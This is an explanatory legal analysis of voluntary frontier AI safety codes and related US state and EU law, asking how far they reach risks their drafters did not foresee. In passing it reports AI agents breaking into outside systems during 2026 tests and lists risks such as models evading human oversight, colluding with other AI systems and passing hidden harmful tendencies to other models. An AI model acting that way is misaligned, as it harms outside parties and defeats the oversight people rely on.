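# Voluntary codes of practice for frontier AI developers and the risks they did not foresee

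## What are the voluntary codes, and what law stands behind them?

A voluntary code of practice for frontier AI is a written set of commitments about how a company will test its most capable AI models, judge how dangerous they are and limit the danger. Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The codes deal mainly with severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. Governments have brokered several of these codes since 2023, and no company has to sign any of them.

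The voluntary codes differ widely in legal force, depending on the law behind them. Two codes can contain almost the same promise to test a model before release, yet breaking it may bring a company bad press under one and a fine under the other. There are currently three arrangements. In the first, a company makes a public promise that no statute refers to. In the second, which California uses, a statute requires the company to publish and follow its own safety framework, a document that explains how it assesses severe risks and what it does at each level of risk. In the third, which the European Union uses, the AI Act imposes general duties on developers, and following a code drafted by outside experts is one way for a company to show that it has met them.

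The differences matter most when a model turns out to pose a novel risk, meaning one that the code's drafters did not foresee. A promise to test for biological and cyber risks does not help much if the danger is of another kind. Whether the company owed anyone a further duty then depends on what the law requires apart from the code.

### Promises with no statute behind them

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration convened seven companies at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archive copy of the White House fact sheet, summarises the companies' promises, and OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* gives all eight in full. The most concrete is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find out what it can do in the wrong hands. The companies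 promised to look especially at biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, the control of physical systems, models that copy themselves, and societal risks such as bias. They also promised to protect their unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to publish reports on what each major new model can and cannot do.

Two clauses limit the commitments. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to models more powerful than the leading ones of the time, which the text lists as GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others. The companies also intended the commitments to last only until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. The text leaves open whose regulations count, so a company could now argue that Californian or European law has ended its promise, and it is unclear who would decide. The Associated Press reporters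 O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The signatories included a Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, and two from the United Arab Emirates. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), goes further than the White House list by committing each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, with thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable. If no safeguard could keep a model below the thresholds, the company promised not to develop or deploy it. The companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate".

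The Seoul text makes some provision for unforeseen risks. The signatories affirmed that they would red-team for "severe and novel threats", and they reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, so long as they explained the change in public. A company can use that second clause to add a newly discovered danger to its framework or to loosen the framework. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments but added that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

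Companies made new voluntary pledges in 2026, even though legislatures had begun to act, after a series of incidents in which AI models hacked outside systems. On 29 September six companies signed a one-page White House accord that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight at board level. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it has no penalties and no timeline (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). On 9 November ten companies and six countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but set no shared limits to risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The latest pledge, the ten Dumfries House Principles, came out in early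 December, and its signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

The US government also has a voluntary scheme for vetting frontier models before release. According to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), the White House had no plans in August 2026 to publish the scheme's framework, and only the participating companies would know the details. Because the terms are secret, nobody outside the scheme can check whether a company has kept to them.

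### Frameworks that a statute makes binding

California was the first American state to require safety frameworks by law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must write, implement and publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they incorporate national standards. They must also update the framework every year and report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025). The Act also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents. Earlier bills in the same session would have required third-party audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI, but neither requirement survived,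 according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and large developers must "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and an amended one, much closer to California's law, on 27 March 2026. The amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million, while California's cap is $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). New York is stricter on incident reports, which developers must file within 72 hours,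 compared with 15 days in California (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*).

Illinois's SB 315, the third of these laws, was signed in July 2026 and also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, an idea that California had dropped. This is the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

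These statutes mostly leave developers to decide how safe is safe enough. Each developer sets that standard in its own framework, and the state then holds the developer to it. This improves on the Seoul commitments, under which a company could drop its framework without legal penalty. But it gives legally cautious developers a reason to promise little, because a vague framework is hard to breach. And if a framework overlooks a risk, a developer can leave that risk unaddressed without breaching the framework.

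### The European duties and the code attached to them

The EU's AI Act starts from the other end, with duties that exist whatever a company has promised. They apply to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. A systemic risk is one specific to the most capable of these models, with significant effects on the EU market that can spread at scale. Article 55(1), in the copy in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, obliges the provider of such a model to do four things:

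- evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, and document that testing;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models) without undue delay;
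- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The second duty is the most relevant to novel risks because it has no list of risks. It covers "possible systemic risks", and the Act's definition of systemic risk refers to effects that are "actual or reasonably foreseeable". For effects that have not yet occurred, the test is what someone could reasonably have foreseen, which may be more than a code's drafters did foresee. As worded, the definition also covers an effect that has already occurred, even if nobody foresaw it.

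These duties bind every provider of such a model on the EU market, whether or not it has signed a code. They have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the AI Office has been able to enforce them for new models since 2 August 2026, but cannot enforce them for models that were already on the market until August 2027.

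The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code from here on) is voluntary, but the legal duties behind it are binding. It has three chapters. Transparency and Copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while Safety and Security is for the few whose models carry systemic risk. The Safety and Security chapter turns the four duties of Article 55(1) into ten commitments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces. A signatory adopts a safety framework, identifies the systemic risks of its model and analyses them, partly through model evaluations. It then decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria it has set itself, and puts safeguards and security measures in place. Before placing the model on the market, it reports on all this to the AI Office. The other commitments cover serious incidents, responsibilities inside the company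 and record-keeping.

All three arrangements call for a safety framework. The Seoul signatories promised to publish one, the American states require one by statute, and it is the first commitment in the safety chapter of the EU Code. A developer could use much the same document for all three, but its legal significance would depend on the jurisdiction. In the EU, following the Code is a way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but it does not conclusively prove compliance.

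### How the EU Code came about

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 led both the Council (the member states' governments) and the European Parliament to draw up such rules, but neither proposed a code of practice. The idea seems to go back to an informal paper of November 2023, in which France, Germany and Italy opposed subjecting general-purpose models to "un-tested norms" and asked instead for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The EU institutions then added codes to the Act in closed negotiations that left no public record.

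The Act allowed nine months for the work, until 2 May 2025. The AI Office picked thirteen independent experts to chair the working groups and write the text without pay. Most came from computer science or AI governance, and a majority held posts outside the EU. Nearly a thousand people attended the opening meeting. The chairs published three drafts, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and took written and oral comments after each. Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Other participants resented this, although the Act gives developers the leading role among participants. The chairs did not need consensus, and they kept some rules that many participants opposed. They delivered the final version on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late. On 1 August, the day before the duties began to apply, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, published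 their findings that the Code was adequate.

The chairs had to sign a declaration that forbids them to disclose details of the drafting until July 2030 unless the AI Office agrees in writing. Anyone checking before then whether the drafters considered a particular risk will have to work mainly from the published drafts and the final text.

### Who signed

As of September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list initially had 26 signatories. Accexible, for example, was still on it in April 2026 but is no longer listed. The large American companies that signed in 2025 all remain.

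xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It objected that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions overreached, as quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). For severe risks this makes no difference, since the chapter xAI signed is the one that deals with them. On transparency and copyright it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

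Meta refused outright to sign the Code (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, three of the main Chinese developers, are not on the list of signatories either. All four can still sign, because the Code has no deadline for signing. Any of them that offers a model with systemic risk in the EU must meet the duties in Article 55(1), whether or not it signs.

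The table compares eight developers across five of the documents. It is based on the companies named when each document was announced and, for the EU Code, on the September 2026 list.

| Developer | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | EU Code | White House accord, Sept. 2026 | Paris Call, Nov. 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
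| Google | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Microsoft | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Amazon | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Mistral AI | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Meta | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| xAI | no | yes | safety chapter only | yes | no |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all five. Meta's row is the most curious, because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted the September 2026 accord himself. Avoiding legal consequences does not explain all of Meta's choices, because it also stayed out of the Paris Call, which has none.

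### Why legislators paired general duties with a code

Detailed rules about AI go out of date fast. The White House commitments of 2023, for example, defined the frontier by reference to GPT-4 and Claude 2, which today's systems surpassed long ago. A voluntary promise is easy to rewrite, but putting that kind of detail in the AI Act would have meant passing new legislation every year or so. A general duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks lasts longer. It also leaves developers free to find cheaper or better ways to comply, and gives the regulator a legal basis for acting on dangers that nobody had named.

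A developer who reads Article 55(1) cannot tell when it has done enough, because the article doesn't specify how many evaluations the first duty requires or how much risk may remain after mitigation. Governor Hochul had the same complaint about the first version of New York's RAISE Act, which in her view imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California leaves most of these details to the developer. New York does too, but the amended Act also empowers the state's financial regulator to write further rules. The EU had outside experts fill in the details, as a stopgap until a European standards body produces a formal technical standard. The Commission had not yet requested that standard when the Code came out.

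The European Code can therefore become outdated sooner than the law behind it. The legal duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks applies no matter when those risks are discovered. The Code's measures reflect what thirteen experts knew in July 2025, although they include a procedure that requires signatories to look for further risks. A company can follow the whole Code and still face questions about whether it has met its legal duty.

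## What does following the EU Code prove?

A developer that follows the EU Code has recognised evidence that it has met its duties under the AI Act, but the Commission can still find that the developer broke the law. The legal basis is Article 55(2), which gives developers of models with systemic risk three ways to show compliance. Following a harmonised standard would prove more than following the Code, but no such standard exists yet for these models.

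### The three sentences of Article 55(2)

In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, the first sentence of Article 55(2) lets providers rely on codes of practice to demonstrate compliance with the four duties in Article 55(1) "until a harmonised standard is published". A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request and that the Commission then cites in the EU's Official Journal. The first sentence doesn't specify how much proof following a code provides, and most of the disagreement about the Code's legal effect comes from that omission.

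The word "until" causes a smaller problem. If a standards body finished a standard only on cybersecurity, the first sentence, read literally, would stop signatories from relying on the Code for any of the four duties, even risk assessment, which the new standard wouldn't cover. A court would probably avoid that result by ending the Code's role only for the duties that the new standard covers.

The second sentence gives a provider that complies with a standard a presumption of conformity, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those obligations". Authorities must then treat the provider as having met those obligations until someone shows otherwise.

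Under the third sentence, everyone else must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". This includes Meta, which refused to sign. The sentence is clumsily drafted, because it applies to providers who do not adhere to an approved code "or" do not comply with a harmonised standard. Taken literally, that includes every signatory, since no harmonised standard exists. The legislators must have meant "neither ... nor", and the Commission applies the sentence that way.

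The Commission still does not appear to have requested a standard for general-purpose models. In July 2026 the EU's legislators told it to request more standards "without undue delay", but that instruction, in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers only high-risk AI systems, which have sensitive uses such as recruitment or medical devices and their own chapter of the Act. The standards for those systems are also late, and the Regulation cites the delay as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The Code's temporary role could therefore last for years, and for now no frontier developer can claim the presumption in the second sentence.

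### How a presumption of conformity works

EU product law has relied on presumptions of this kind since the 1980s. Legislators write short "essential requirements", for example that a toy must not present a choking hazard. The Commission asks a standards body, often CEN or CENELEC, to work out the technical detail, such as how small the parts of a toy for toddlers may be. Experts, many from industry, draft the standard and try to reach consensus. The Commission then checks the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. The presumption begins only with that citation. Manufacturers may ignore the standard and prove in some other way that their product meets the essential requirements.

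If a standard turns out to have missed something, a member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection under Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standards. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. A restriction can remove the presumption for one faulty clause and leave the rest in place. The AI Act requires the Commission and the AI Board to monitor and evaluate codes regularly, but it has no such objection procedure for them, so member states have no formal way to challenge a single clause.

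Since December 2024, the General Product Safety Regulation, (EU) 2023/988, has required consumer products to be safe where no more specific safety rules apply. Under Article 7, a product that meets a cited European standard is presumed safe, but only for the risks and risk categories that the standard covers. For example, if a standard for nursery furniture covers only tipping over and trapped fingers, meeting it creates no presumption that the paint is non-toxic. Authorities can also act against a product that meets the standard if they have evidence that it is dangerous.

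Codes carry less weight in that Regulation. Where no presumption applies, Article 8 lists factors that authorities should consider when judging whether a product is safe, including the sector's codes of good practice, the state of the art and what consumers can reasonably expect. Following its industry's code counts in a manufacturer's favour, but the authority weighs that against everything else.

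Article 55(2) of the AI Act limits the presumption to the *obligations* that a standard covers, whereas the product safety rule limits it to the risks covered. This difference could matter for novel risks. A future standard for frontier models will probably describe a process for finding risks, testing for them and deciding which are acceptable. A developer that had followed every step could argue that the standard covered the whole duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, so the presumption extended to a danger nobody had thought of. The manufacturer with the toxic paint could not argue this, because its standard would have to cover the risk itself. The developer's argument seems plausible on the wording, but it would only secure a presumption, which the Commission could rebut with evidence that the developer had failed to deal with a risk it should have found.

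A presumption also works only within the law that creates it. The leading case is *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14), which the EU's Court of Justice decided in October 2016. An Irish builder had bought crushed rock for a youth centre in Dublin. The rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the floors and ceilings cracked. EU law presumed that construction products were fit for use if they met a harmonised standard, and there was one for this type of material. The Court held that this presumption did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the rock was of merchantable quality under ordinary sales law. The presumption was meant to let products move freely between member states, and it did not settle what a seller owed a buyer. By the same reasoning, even a full presumption under the AI Act would not decide a customer's contract claim against a frontier developer.

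The Court also held in *James Elliott* that it can interpret a harmonised standard, even though a private body wrote it, because the standard is part of EU law. It pointed to the Commission's control over the process, from requesting the standard to publishing its reference in the Official Journal. Nobody has tested whether the EU Code has the same status. The Court might well agree to interpret the Code, since the AI Office organised the drafting and the Commission assessed the result, but it could also refuse because the Code has weaker legal effect.

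### Do signatories enjoy a presumption?

Commentators disagree about what following the Code proves. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as offering a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume that developers who follow it are complying with the law. A law firm writing on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, expects signatories to benefit from a presumption for the duties that the Code covers. According to *The AI Act's GPAI Code* (2025), a commentary on the second draft, the presumption begins when the AI Office finds a code adequate.

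Other lawyers read the law the opposite way. Mishcon de Reya (2025), a British law firm, noted twelve days after publication that the Code promised less paperwork and more legal certainty but did not provide a presumption of conformity. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* goes further and denies that the Code provides legal certainty. The Commission itself seems to have ruled out a presumption. According to the trade publication PYMNTS, its guidance from the summer of 2025 explained that signing the Code would not provide one, although the AI Office could consider a provider's adherence when monitoring its compliance.

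Still, the AI Act's wording gives some support to a presumption. Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code to "demonstrate" compliance, which usually means to prove it. Its third sentence requires other providers to show "alternative adequate means", which implies that following a code is itself an adequate means. The GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, is worded more cautiously. Its Article 24(3) lets a company use adherence to an approved code "as an element" in demonstrating compliance, a qualification the AI Act leaves out.

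A signatory could also quote the European Commission. In a Q&A last updated in July 2026, the Commission says that the Code helps providers meet the Act's duties without extending them or adding new ones. It has also found that the Code covers those duties. A company that has done everything in the Code would therefore seem to have met all of the duties.

That argument fails because the Code lets signatories set their own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. Two companies can follow the same procedure and release models with very different levels of danger. The Commission can hold that the Code addresses every duty and still find that a particular signatory, using its own criteria, has failed one of them.

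The wording of Article 55(2) also counts against a presumption. Its first sentence, on codes, doesn't mention one, while its second expressly grants one for harmonised standards. If codes already had the same effect, this difference would be hard to explain. Elsewhere, the legislators were explicit when they wanted this kind of result. Article 41 gives a presumption to providers who follow "common specifications", which are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself when standards are missing. Under the 2026 amendments, high-risk systems that meet certain conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act "shall be deemed to comply" with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

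The objectives at the start of the Code don't settle whether following it creates a presumption of conformity. Opponents of a presumption often cite the statement there that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" (quoted from the Future of Life Institute's copy). But a presumption isn't conclusive either, since contrary evidence can defeat it, so the statement is consistent with both readings. The chairs who wrote it also had no power to decide what Article 55(2) means.

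The best evidence is Recital 41 of the July 2026 amending Regulation, which states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles but not to override them, and the amendment left Article 55(2) itself unchanged, so a court could in theory disagree with the recital. But the recital fits the wording of that provision's second sentence, and the Parliament and the Council adopted both the Regulation and the original Act. It is now hard to argue that signatories get a presumption of conformity.

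Some commentators may have been describing a practical effect rather than a legal one. If the Commission spends its time checking whether signatories follow the Code, a signatory that follows it will seldom have to prove anything more. CSET's explanation of the term is close to this. The distinction matters once the Commission suspects a violation. A presumption would require the Commission to treat the company as compliant until someone had shown otherwise, but without one, the Commission weighs the company's adherence along with the other evidence.

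Evidence that a company followed the code can still be substantial. Signatories must keep their reports to the AI Office up to date and document how they implement the safety chapter. If a novel risk appears later, those records will show what the company looked for, how, and when. They will help a company that searched widely and missed something obscure, but they could be the most damaging evidence in a case against a company whose own tests had picked up the problem.

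### What counts as an "approved" code

Under the third sentence of Article 55(2), a provider that follows a code avoids having to show alternative means of compliance only if the code is "approved". The meaning of "approved" was unclear from the start, because Article 56(6) originally contained two procedures. In the first, the AI Office and the AI Board assessed whether a code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and published their findings. In the second, the Commission could "approve" a code through an implementing act and give it "general validity" across the EU. An implementing act is a binding Commission measure, and a committee of member-state representatives votes on the draft.

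Only the second procedure used the word "approve", which suggested that the adequacy assessment was not enough. One early Commission answer seemed to agree, since it tied using the Code as proof to approval by implementing act. By the time the Code came out, the Commission had settled on the easier route. According to its *General FAQ* (2025), providers could rely on the Code once the AI Office and the Board had assessed it as adequate.

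The Commission published its assessment on 1 August 2025. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* describes this opinion as confirming that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation, the opinion left the Board to issue its own assessment and kept the Code subject to monitoring, evaluation and possible adaptation. These assessments compared the Code with the Act and did not examine whether any company follows the Code or whether any particular model is safe. They also concern the text of July 2025. The Commission must keep evaluating the Code, but a finding from August 2025 cannot show that it deals well with a danger that emerged a year later.

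The Commission did not use its other power, to give the Code general validity, and it was unclear what that would have meant. *The AI Act’s GPAI Code* compares general validity to German labour law, where the state can extend a collective agreement to employers who never signed it. On that reading, the Commission could have imposed the Code on every provider. The commentary also considers a narrower reading from data protection law, in which general validity only extends a code's effect to all member states, but finds it less convincing for the AI Act, where the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. On a third, intermediate reading, the Code would have become the only way to prove compliance, so companies could no longer have proposed alternatives.

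Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, ended the debate by removing the Commission's power to approve codes by implementing act and give them general validity. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether codes cover the duties, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes its assessment. Recital 41 says the EU should adopt harmonised conditions "only where strictly necessary", to make the Act easier to implement. The legislators saw no need for formal approval because codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity.

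The legislators did not update Article 55(2), which still refers to an "approved code of practice", although nobody now has the power to approve a code for general-purpose models. Read strictly, the article would require every signatory to demonstrate alternative means of compliance, which would make signing almost pointless. Recital 41 supports a more sensible reading, that providers should be able to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate. However, the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, bases this on Articles 53(4) and 54(2). Article 54 is about the representatives whom companies from outside the EU must appoint, so the legislators almost certainly meant 55(2).

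"Approved" therefore now means "assessed as adequate", and the EU Code qualifies. The Commission itself assessed the Code as adequate in August 2025, and although this was before the new procedure, there is little reason to think that the assessment lapsed.

The amendment matters more for companies that refuse to sign. General validity might have allowed the Commission to extend the Code to Meta or DeepSeek. Without it, a non-signatory can always propose its own means of compliance, however many of its competitors adopt the Code. The Commission can still write common rules under Article 56(9) if it finds the Code inadequate, but it would then be rejecting a Code that most large American developers have signed.

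### What the Commission promises signatories

Since the Code brings no presumption of conformity, its main attraction is how the European Commission has promised to treat signatories. The Commission will focus enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code, and it offers them "increased trust" because they are open about their measures. The AI Office chairs a Signatory Taskforce, where it works with the companies on applying the Code consistently. The Act also allows the Commission to take a company's commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

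Companies that don't sign the Code can expect more work. They have to report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the Code's. The Commission has also warned that it may ask these companies more often for information and for access to test their models, because it will know less about how they comply. The Code is thus the benchmark even for companies that reject it. A developer that carried out every measure without signing would still have to write a gap analysis, though a short one.

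Signatories also had a year of leniency. In its Q&A, the European Commission promised not to reproach them for violating the Act if they did not fully implement every commitment right after signing. It would assume good faith and help them comply fully. In the slightly less generous wording of the separate FAQ, the AI Office would "not necessarily" treat such companies as having broken their commitments. The difference hardly matters now because the year is over and the Commission can fine signatories too.

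The remaining promises concern how the Commission will use its powers and do not change the duties in Article 55(1). The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which set out how non-signatories should report, have a similar status. They state that they are not legally binding, though they will guide enforcement. Such documents can still have some legal force. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about competition fines, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may not depart from its own published guidelines without reasons compatible with equal treatment. A signatory could use that ruling to demand an explanation if the Commission suddenly ignored its adherence to the Code, although an online FAQ is a much weaker basis than formal guidelines. A dangerous capability that the Code had not anticipated would probably be a sufficient reason for the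 Commission to disregard that adherence.

Signing could even increase a company's risk of enforcement. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* warned in early 2025 that regulators might first pursue companies that broke their promises, while companies that had promised nothing avoided attention. It suggested a safe harbour, a rule protecting companies from punishment if they made good-faith efforts to keep their commitments. The final Code has no such rule. The closest signatories got was the Commission's year of leniency. They can withdraw their signatures at any time, but would then have to explain their own measures, as Meta does.

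## Which new risks does a code reach, and which does it miss?

A company's compliance with the EU Code is useful evidence about a new risk only if the Code required the company to look for that risk. The safety chapter covers much more than the four risks it names, because it also requires signatories to search for others. It is less effective against risks that build up slowly while a model is in use, and it doesn't apply to models outside the AI Act's definition of general-purpose AI.

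### Six ways in which a risk can be new

- The harm itself may be of a new kind. Public authorities might all come to rely on one model, for example, and its invented facts could gradually corrupt their records.
- A known harm may have a new source, such as a capability that nobody expected. A model might pass a hidden harmful tendency on to other models trained on its output.
- There may be a new pathway to a known harm. Someone could get help with a biological weapon by splitting the work into hundreds of harmless-looking tasks and giving them to different AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision.
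- The harm may come at an unexpected stage, before release or while only the developer is using the model, as when AI agents broke into outside systems during tests in 2026.
- A known harm may grow to a new scale. Hacking is old, but in June 2026 the EU's watchdog for financial stability issued a warning about it, the European Systemic Risk Board's *systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026).
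- The model may be outside the code's scope. A model that designs proteins could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, yet probably doesn't count as general-purpose.

A single incident can be new in several of these ways at once.

### How signatories must search

Commitment 2 and Appendix 1 of the safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, set out the search in four steps:

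1. The company lists risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code gives about a dozen examples to draw on, including major accidents, damage to public mental health, discrimination, concentration of power and harm to "non-human welfare".
2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk on the list. The Code names 14 capabilities as possible sources, such as evading human oversight. It adds 10 propensities (tendencies in how a model behaves), such as colluding with other AI systems, and 13 further factors, such as access to tools or the number of users.
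3. It decides which of the risks meet the Act's definition of systemic risk.
4. It adds four "specified" risks, whatever the analysis has shown.

The four specified risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model; cyber offence, meaning large-scale and sophisticated attacks; and harmful manipulation, which distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

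The list of sources is "non-exhaustive", so a signatory can't ignore a dangerous capability just because the drafters left it out. When signatories compile their own list, they must also consider outside information, including incidents and near misses involving similar models, and anything relevant that the AI Office or the Act's scientific panel of independent experts has told them or published. The AI Office can therefore alert every signatory to a new danger without amending the Code, but a signatory could still consider the warning and conclude that the risk isn't systemic.

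A novel risk is most likely to drop out at that point, because the Act's definition is vague. Theodoros Karathanasis, whose paper is discussed in Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, asks whether developers will exploit unclear and overlapping terms such as "high-impact" and "significant impact". Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act turns uncertainty about these models into a flexible legal category without resolving it. The first scholarly commentary on this part of the Act avoids a single reading, and its editor, Christoph Winter, says that many of the most important provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation" (quoted in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law*, 2026).

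### Scenarios, tests and monitoring

Once a company has identified a systemic risk, it must write scenarios of how the risk might materialise. These feed into its risk modelling, which traces the pathways from the model to the harm. This is the Code's main tool against new pathways. The Code requires only that the number of scenarios and their level of detail be "appropriate".

The company must then test the model, and some of the testing must be open-ended, to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". A tester might give the model a long task and some tools and watch what it does. The Code prescribes this testing for each risk the company has already identified. Open-ended testing for cyber offence may well turn up something unrelated to hacking, which the company would have to add to its list. But the Code doesn't clearly require the company to run any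 tests without a particular risk in mind.

After release, signatories must monitor how the model behaves and how people use it. The Code suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, rewarding people who report flaws and watching public forums for patterns of misuse. Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed as safe. The evaluators may publish their findings, and the signatory can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. Independent evaluation is probably the best protection the Code offers against risks that a company never thought of, since outsiders can look for them.

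New findings must lead to new assessments. A signatory must review its safety framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate, for instance after a near miss involving another company's similar model. It must also update its report to the AI Office if something undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. For its most capable models, it must generally update the report every six months anyway. For each update, the company must repeat the full process, including the search for unlisted risks, although it can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate.

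The Code is less demanding before release. It covers a model's whole life, and a signatory may continue to develop or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. But the full process is compulsory only before the model goes on the market and when the report needs updating. Earlier in development, the company can run "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points it chooses itself, and must examine the risks more thoroughly if the results call for it. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by the Dutch AI policy organisation ALLAI, describes the multi-step process as something companies should also follow before a large training run. That would be sensible, but the text doesn't require it. A dangerous model that the company keeps for its own use might never go through the full process.

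The chapter's recitals favour a broad search for risks. Recital (g) invokes the precautionary principle for systemic risks that cannot yet be fully assessed because scientific data are lacking. Under it, companies should also extrapolate from current trends in research and adoption when they identify risks. A signatory would therefore find it hard to justify ignoring a danger that today's models are just short of posing. Under recital (i), the chapter should be read in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so a narrow reading of the lists is unlikely to succeed.

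In Recital (f), the signatories agree that if a company can show that another method gives equal or better safety more efficiently, that method advances the state of the art and deserves consideration for wider use. The Code also requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations and risk modelling. This standard rises as the science improves, so a test that met it in July 2025 may not meet it today.

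### When missing a risk breaks the Code

A signatory that tests for the four specified risks and looks for no others has broken the Code, even if no one is harmed, because it has skipped the first three steps of the search. If it listed another risk but dismissed it, whether it broke the Code depends on its reasons. It has to describe its search in the report to the AI Office, and in cases of doubt it must interpret Appendix 1 in good faith, considering how likely and how severe the harm would be. Dismissing a severe danger in one sentence would probably not meet that requirement.

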